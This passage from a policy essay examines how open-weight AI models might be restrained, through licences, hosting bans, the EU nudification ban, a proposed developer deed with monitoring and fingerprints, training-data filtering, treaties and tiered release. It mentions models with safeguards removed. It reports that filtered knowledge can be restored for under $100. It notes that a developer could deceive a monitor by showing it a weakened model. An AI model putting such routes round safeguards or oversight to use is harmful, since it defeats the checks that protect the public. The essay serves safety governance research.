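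The law may not help a developer that does sue. Copyright protects human authorship, and a court might decide that numbers produced by automated training have no author. The licence would then be just a contract, which generally binds only the people who accepted it, so it might not bind someone who got the file from a third party.

DeepSeek has largely stopped using licences to restrict how people use its models. Its earlier licences banned a list of uses, including any military use, but since January 2025 it has mainly used the MIT licence, which only requires users to keep the copyright notice and licence text. Its December policy limits what DeepSeek releases, not what people do with a model after release. DeepSeek loses little direct control over criminals by dropping the list, since they would ignore it anyway. But use restrictions can influence a company that has lawyers, and they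 give a hosting site grounds to remove a modified model. Under the MIT licence, the site has to rely on its own rules.

### A ban on hosting

A government could instead order the intermediaries to act. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, opposes a general ban on open models but wants the United States to test them and outlaw any that prove too dangerous. He thinks such a ban could work because people would have to download an outlawed model from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on computers rented from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach those companies.

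MacCarthy expects that outlawing a model would make it as unattractive to ordinary users as other goods on the dark web. He quotes the usual objection from the reporter Tony Peng, that a ban would stop only "legitimate American companies and researchers". MacCarthy compares this to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns, and replies that governments ban guns and child sexual abuse material even though criminals break those laws. He accepts that a ban would be hard to enforce against foreign hosts and users, and proposes cooperation with China to deal with them.

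The comparison with child abuse material is the strongest part of his case, because hosts already look for such material. The Oxford team found no models on Civitai designed to produce photorealistic images of children, and the site reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for abuse material. But Wang and colleagues later counted 1,105 models across the eight sites that were advertised for sexual content involving minors. Their category doesn't separate drawings from realistic images.

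People could still get open models without an American platform, contrary to MacCarthy's claim that they would have to use one. ModelScope, a Chinese hosting site, also offers them, and people can share files directly. A ban could hinder someone whose model needs a large rented server, provided the cloud company knew what its customer was running, but it would hardly affect someone running an 8-gigabyte image model at home.

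*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026), written three weeks before MacCarthy's article, argues that restricting open models would burden experiments and safety research. Like the signatories of July's open letter, Stout also defends open models as a source of competition and a tool for defenders. Outlawing only models that fail a test would be less of a burden than the broad restrictions Stout had in mind, but most of the burden would still fall on lawful users, as it did when wallets and websites cut off Tornado Cash. A ban may still be worthwhile if the model can help a novice build a weapon, because making the model harder to find could prevent harm even though experts would still get it.

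Stout also sees a legal obstacle to banning a free file. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind the Tornado Cash sanctions, exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. He thinks courts are more likely to uphold measures aimed at services and transactions than such a ban, which would favour rules for cloud companies over rules about downloading.

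### The European ban on "nudification" apps

Since 2 December 2026 the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that make sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material (European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026)). The ban covers "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of such a system (quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026)). The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

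The ban also prohibits companies from offering general image generators in the EU without adequate safeguards against such images, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection, according to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. This is easiest to enforce against a hosted service, because a regulator can order the company to change the service for all users at once. One such service is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that it produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

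What counts as an adequate safeguard is less clear for a model that people download, since they can remove the safeguard. The AI Act's exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't extend to banned practices, so a developer can't escape the prohibition by giving its system away. But the Act distinguishes an AI system from a model, which needs other software before anyone can use it, and a LoRA file on a hosting site may not count as a system. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Critics therefore have a written text to dispute, which the payment companies never gave Civitai's users.

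Hosting sites have a separate duty under the EU's Digital Services Act to deal with reports of illegal content. A small foreign site may leave a market rather than comply with its rules. Civitai, for example, blocked British visitors in July 2025, when Britain's Online Safety Act imposed new duties on such sites. The company said it couldn't manage the legal and financial burden.

The EU's AI Act generally doesn't impose duties on individuals who use a system for purely personal purposes, so criminal law has to deal with people who make images at home. A 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to create sexual deepfakes of someone without consent and share them publicly, if this is likely to cause serious harm. The directive doesn't require member states to punish a person who makes such an image and keeps it private. National law can make that a crime too,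 but the police would first have to learn that the image exists.

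## Which mechanisms could reach open-weight developers and users

Outsiders can rarely see how someone uses a model at home, so a limit usually has to apply to the developer before release, the site that hosts the file, or a supplier of whatever the user needs next. The eight cases give some idea of when such limits hold.

| Outsider | Gain from accepting | Who checked | Cost of refusing | Measured result |
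|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed groups with landmines | Standing, mine-clearance aid, pressure on their own government | Geneva Call, where governments let it in | Almost none | Estimated yearly chance of mine use falls from 50% to about 16%, with very wide uncertainty |
| DNA sellers | Less liability, less risk of heavy regulation | Nobody, before the 2026 US policy | Almost none | 36 of 38 shipped 1918 influenza fragments in a test |
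| Taiwan's chemical industries | Continued exports | Taiwan's own authorities; air samples for CFCs | Possible loss of markets | CFC use reported as zero from 1996; Taipei's air close to the global background by 2012 |
| Publishers of encryption and gun files | Legal sales abroad, safety from prosecution | US officials | Prison, fines, lost sales | Netscape weakened its export browser; gun files spread before the takedown |
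| Chinese AI developers under chip controls | Nothing for limiting releases | US officials | The controls applied regardless | Delays, probably of months; Zhipu kept publishing |
| Tornado Cash's users and the companies serving them | Safety from prosecution | Anyone, on a public ledger | Prosecution, blocked accounts | Weekly deposits fell 74% |
| DeepSeek and MiniMax | Less blame, goodwill in Beijing, models to sell | Themselves; outsiders after release | Unclear | MiniMax is withholding some attack skills; DeepSeek has announced no refusal |
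| Civitai | A chance of keeping card payments | Payment companies | Loss of card payments | It removed models of real people; over 5,000 soon appeared on another site |

### When limits held

Most outsiders that accepted a limit wanted something they could get only by accepting it. The Moro rebels hoped to govern, and Netscape wanted to sell abroad. Zhipu had nothing to gain by changing its releases and didn't change them. Taiwan fits this pattern least, because it finished phasing out CFCs after its largest customer had decided that the trade ban didn't cover Taiwan. But it had begun preparing before that decision, so expecting a loss can be enough to persuade an outsider to comply if compliance is cheap. Chinese developers have less reason to expect a loss, because they watched Washington prepare to blacklist DeepSeek and then hold off.

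Limits also worked better while somebody still controlled the product. The US government kept Netscape from exporting its browser with strong encryption for years, but it ordered the design files for the Liberator, a 3D-printed pistol, taken offline only after 100,000 downloads. Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer, is the exception, since its use fell sharply after US sanctions even though nobody could alter or withdraw it. But it depended on outside operators and many users, and a model on a private computer needs neither.

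A single refusal matters much more for some technologies than for others. When a rebel army destroys its mines, those mines are gone whatever other armies do, but a buyer of dangerous DNA needs only one careless seller. Chip controls still seem to have slowed Chinese companies that found chips in other countries, because a smuggled chip serves only one buyer at a time. A leaked file of model weights can serve everybody, so nearly every developer with a comparable model has to accept a limit on weights for it to work.

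Independent checking mattered too. Outsiders could count the Polisario Front's mines and sample Taipei's air, but the DNA sellers went 14 years without a common public test and then did badly in one. Taiwan may well have obeyed the Chemical Weapons Convention with no inspector on the island, but other governments have to trust that it did. Relying on trust is harder to accept for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall it after release.

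### A large developer that wants customers and standing

A company such as DeepSeek has customers, investors and a reputation to protect, and it alone holds a finished model until it uploads the weights. The best mechanism is therefore to give the company access to certain benefits on the condition that it promises to act before the upload. A government might offer chips, public contracts or easier entry to its market if the company agrees to test the finished model and, where necessary, withhold the weights.

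The landmine record suggests which developers would accept limits. Konaev and Fazal (2018), in *Can International Humanitarian Law Restrain Armed Groups?*, found that strong separatist groups were almost 60% more likely to sign Geneva Call's deed than weak ones. Separatists want foreign recognition, but only the stronger ones can do without a cheap weapon. Open release is similarly useful to developers that are behind, while those near the front have other ways to earn money and can more easily keep a model closed.

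As with Taiwan, a threat to close a market works only if the developer expects to lose more by being shut out than by complying. It fails against a developer that earns little there or would lose many users by delaying a release. It also fails if one rival refuses to comply, because the public then gets a similar model anyway. Agreement among developers may still be feasible, since only a handful of companies publish open-weight models close to the frontier, and five DNA sellers managed to agree on a standard.

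### Groups that modify and republish models

After an open-weight model is released, other people alter it and post their own versions. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced models with the safeguards deliberately removed, including hundreds based on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss.

A deed of commitment suits open-weight developers and users poorly. Geneva Call requires a chain of command that can carry out orders, and a maker of modified models may be one person known only by a username. But people who publish such models usually want others to use them, so the hosting site has some leverage over them when they upload. Although testing every upload would be expensive and mostly pointless, the site could set conditions for the few models whose developer has reported a dangerous capability.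 It could list a modified version of these only if a named person takes responsibility for it and it passes the original safety tests again.

Stricter rules at model hosts would make the most dangerous versions harder to find, but determined users would still get them. The day after Civitai tightened its rules, an archive site copied models on a large scale. Strict rules also burden researchers who need an unguarded model for legitimate work, so hosts would have to let them apply for access.

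### A private user who already has the file

None of the mechanisms in the eight cases reliably reaches model weights stored on a private disk. A government can still influence what the weights contain before release, and can monitor the resources users need afterwards.

What a user needs besides the model depends on the harm. Someone trying to make a virus may have to order DNA, so a seller that screens orders may be able to stop them when no AI developer could. Someone using the largest models for hacking probably has to rent a server, but the cloud company may see only an ordinary customer, so the target's own defences are a more dependable obstacle. Someone making sexual images of a real person needs only a home computer and a photograph. Courts can punish the maker and websites can refuse to host the image, but usually only after it has been made.

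### A deed of commitment for developers

A deed for open-weight developers could borrow from the landmine deed, in which Geneva Call combines a ban with monitoring, internal orders and publicity. Its main clauses might read as follows:

1. The developer will publish a covered model's weights only under this deed. A model is covered if its training took more than 10^25 operations, or if it can complete any task on an agreed list of dangerous tasks.
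2. Before release, the developer will test the model without the filters on its hosted service, and again after trying to retrain it for misuse. It will not publish a model that exceeds the limits in the annex, whatever rivals have released.
3. At least 60 days before release, the developer will notify the monitor, let it test the model, and deposit a digital fingerprint of the file. It will also give approved security teams access so that they can start repairing any weaknesses the model finds.
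4. The developer will keep a dated record of its tests, decisions and internal objections. The monitor may read all of it, and the developer will publish a summary.
5. The developer will forbid any upload without two signatures, one from outside the product team, and will discipline anyone who breaks this rule. It will protect employees who report breaches to the monitor.
6. The monitor may publicise compliance or a breach, including before a release.
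7. The developer may withdraw with six months' notice, but a model already under test stays covered.

The fixed limits in the second clause avoid a weakness in DeepSeek's policy, which allows a rival's release to lower the level of review. OpenAI has already tried the retraining test. Özcan and colleagues report that the company delayed gpt-oss in 2025, trained it to carry out malicious tasks under controlled conditions, and released it after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests.

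A digital fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one number in the file changes the code. Anyone who downloads the official release can use it to check whether they have the model the monitor tested. The monitor doesn't need to keep a copy, which a thief might steal.

The deed requires internal orders because leaders can sign a promise and do little to carry it out. Of the 34 signatories in Geneva Call's 2007 progress report, 29 had cooperated with monitoring, but only 21 had reportedly taken steps to enforce the deed.

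### Who would monitor the deed, and what signatories would get

The monitor would need technical skill, money and the trust of companies in rival countries. The British and American government institutes have the skill, but a Chinese company might hesitate to show its records to either. Concordia AI in Beijing already tests DeepSeek's models, though American officials might not accept its findings alone. A joint team based in a third country, with one Chinese and one non-Chinese member signing each finding, seems more likely to satisfy both the Chinese and American governments. It would be slower, and the deed would need a rule for when the two signers disagree.

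A home government could still keep the monitor out. Konaev and Fazal report that the Free Aceh Movement in Indonesia declined to sign the landmine deed because the government would not allow inspections. China's draft export rules leave a partial way around this problem because they do not treat foreign use of a model over the internet as an export. A foreign monitor could therefore run many tests without receiving the weights, but the developer would have to do the retraining itself while the monitor watched.

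Signatories would also need something in return. Konaev and Fazal warn that separatists who sign to win recognition will almost certainly be disappointed, but they consider help with mine clearance a real benefit. A developer could get free independent testing, credit under the European code of practice, and preference in public contracts. Access to American chips would be worth more, but Washington would have to change its policy and accept that doing so would strengthen Chinese industry. If the deed offered only a certificate, it would mostly attract companies that already planned to comply.

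The 60-day delay would be the hardest clause to get developers to accept. Zhipu released three versions of its GLM model between June and November 2026, so two months is a large part of a product's life. If every signatory waits, none falls much behind another, but a developer outside the deed gains two months on all of them.

### Whether a monitor could catch a breach in time

During the 60 days, the monitor could find that a model exceeds a limit or that the developer left a bad result out of its record. It could then object, and publicise the objection if the developer went ahead anyway. This warning would come early enough to matter, unlike most warnings from mine inspections.

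A monitor could not catch a developer's unannounced upload in time, because other people would probably have copies of the model before the monitor confirmed what had happened. The same is true if the developer shows the monitor a weakened version and publishes a different one, since the fingerprint would prove the deception only after the release.

Hosting sites could make some of these breaches harder by agreeing to hold any file from a signatory's account until the monitor confirms its fingerprint. This would stop a careless upload, a rogue employee, or a company that changes its mind under commercial pressure, but not a company willing to use its own server. The deed would therefore help mainly with developers that intend to keep their word but might slip, which probably describes most institutions that sign such promises.

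### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can also try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous subject. The developer must decide to do this months before release, but the people who later download the model do not need to consent.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They used the full text for one model and removed documents related to biological threats for the others. A program first searched each document for words from a list, and more than 90% of documents passed. In one version, a small AI model then checked some of the flagged documents so that harmless biology could stay. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

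O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with questions about related but less dangerous biology. On the version that did not show the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. On unrelated subjects, they did about as well as the unfiltered model. The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models that were trained on the knowledge and whose developers tried to suppress it afterward. Further training on harmless text did not restore the knowledge, so a well-meaning user would be unlikely to undo the protection by accident.

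Filtering removes dangerous information from what a model remembers, but the models could still use such information when somebody supplied it, because a capable model can reason about a text it has never seen. None of the defences tested withstood a combination of attacks.

Two later studies used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases, instead of whole documents, from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. When whole documents were removed, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because the models that worry governments are much bigger.

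*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with regular training steps that made the model worse at medicine. At about a billion weights, restoring the lost knowledge took 2.09 million tokens of text, 20 times as much as the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. But that is only roughly 0.01% of the 20 billion or so tokens the model was originally trained on, which is not much of a barrier to an attacker in itself.

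The main reason for doubt is that a filter can be cheap to undo. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested models that work with proteins. Some of the researchers work at AISI, which also took part in *Deep Ignorance*. They left viral proteins out of training and again found that larger models lost more of the unwanted ability and kept their other abilities. But even for their largest model, with 3 billion weights, restoring the main viral ability cost only $47–79 in computing.

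Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. That is the price of the longest attack O'Brien and colleagues ran, which they say their models resisted, so fully restoring the removed knowledge may cost more. The cost would have to be vastly higher to deter a serious attacker. The estimate also assumes that the attacker has suitable data and knows how to use it. Filtering therefore protects best when the removed material is hard to find, and tighter restrictions on access to the most sensitive biological databases would make it more effective.

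The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight biology model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that some of the ability this was meant to prevent could still be recovered, in some cases without retraining. Developers that rely on data filtering should therefore also test what the finished model can do.

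It is also unclear how far these results apply to the largest models or to hacking. MiniMax's M4 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Knowledge of a particular virus is fairly separate from most other knowledge, but finding a software flaw uses the same skills as repairing one, so removing everything useful to hackers would probably make a model a poor programming assistant. Maiwald and colleagues describe a possible compromise, in which training confines a dangerous skill to a small part of the model. The developer deletes that part from the public version and keeps the full version for trusted users. MiniMax wants to offer two versions of M4 along similar lines, though it has not said how it separates them.

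Filtering is still worth requiring for biology. It costs the developer little, ordinary use doesn't undo it, and anyone can test the published model for the missing knowledge. It would stop some novices and slow others. It shouldn't persuade a developer to publish a model that would otherwise be too dangerous to release.

### Treaties with rules for non-members

Some people think voluntary measures are far too weak for the most advanced AI. The American Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) believes that superintelligence built with today's methods would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's proposal for a treaty led by the United States and China. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also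 proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

Under the MIRI proposal, members would ban training that uses more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European Union's threshold for stricter duties, and supervise anything above 10^22. They would also track down existing AI chips and require any group of more than 16 H100-class chips to be kept at a monitored site. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

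Scher and colleagues argue that restraint by a few countries would not last. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did. They therefore aim much of the treaty at states that do not join. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members would not have to enforce the ban on outsiders themselves but would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by others. A related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, uses similar wording for development "by and within non-Party states and jurisdictions".

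In an essay, the MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes rewards and penalties. Countries that join would share the coalition's computing power for approved purposes, and poorer ones would get help with costs. Countries that stay out would lose access to chips and chipmaking machines, and members could ban imports of their AI services. Members' citizens could not fund, teach or assist the banned research anywhere. A country or company that still tried to build superintelligence would face sanctions, then cyber operations, and finally the seizure or disabling of its hardware.

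Of the three positions, only this one offers a way to deal with a determined developer in a third country. The eight cases offer some support, since chips are a real chokepoint and Taiwan changed its industry while it feared for its exports. But the same essay lists Taiwan among the countries the coalition would need, because Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips. China, as a leading member, would be very unlikely to let Taiwan sign as a state. The coalition would have to bind its most important supplier as an outsider or admit it as an "economy", as APEC does.

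The proposal also has to keep up with better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^24 operations today would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and a developer could then reach it without supervision. They therefore want to restrict research as well as training, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They also concede that governments do not yet have the will for such an agreement. *Local detours on a narrow path* argues, about a different treaty proposal, that such plans tend to misjudge how a one-party state like China makes decisions.

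The treaty would do little about models people already have, because it allows existing AI to stay in use. Scher and colleagues say that controls on running models would have to be more invasive than controls on training them. They conclude that governments must act before anyone trains a dangerous model.

### Release in tiers

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, believe most models can stay open. They would match the form of release to the demonstrated risk. Anyone could download an ordinary model. Approved researchers could download a more dangerous one, and others could use it in a sandbox, without getting the weights. Özcan and colleagues compare this to medical databases such as the UK Biobank, which check who is asking before they share sensitive records. They accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release.

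The approach fits how cautious companies already behave and preserves much of the scientific value of openness. It would work best if government safety institutes set the tests, because a company can now publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

A leak undermines approved downloads more for models than for medical records, because a leaked record harms the people in it, while a leaked model becomes available to everyone. If a developer gives the weights to 200 laboratories and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 63%. Sandboxes avoid this problem, but their users depend on the owner's permission and computers, as users of closed models do.

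Tiers also bind only the developers that adopt them. Özcan and colleagues don't claim that tiered release is enough by itself, and they pair it with research on stronger safeguards and with preparation for misuse, which they say should accompany regulation rather than replace it.

### The case for investing in defence

Others would put most of the effort into defence, since nobody can control copies of open weights. Repairing a program helps protect it from attackers who haven't agreed to any limits, whether they use open, closed or stolen models or no AI at all. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, DeepSeek's policy is also to weigh how open weights help defenders when it decides on a release.

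Özcan and colleagues suggest starting with national teams that watch for AI-assisted attacks, exercises that combine cyberattacks with biological emergencies, closer control of dangerous laboratory materials, and stricter screening of DNA orders.

Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may remain much cheaper than any defence. Even where defenders eventually win, they may be too late to prevent some harm. If closed models gain a hacking skill four to seven months before open ones, defenders can use that time to find and repair weaknesses. But if software makers take two months to write a repair and hospitals take another six to install it, the hospitals remain exposed for one to four months after the open model appears. Delaying the open model's release by 60 days would shorten that period and might eliminate it, which is a good reason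 to combine the two approaches.

For software and DNA, defence deserves a large share of the funding, because attackers have to get past systems that other people own and can improve. Defence helps much less when someone's face appears in a sexual image, because no software repair can protect a person whose photograph is already public. Those victims still depend on hosting sites, payment companies and the criminal law.
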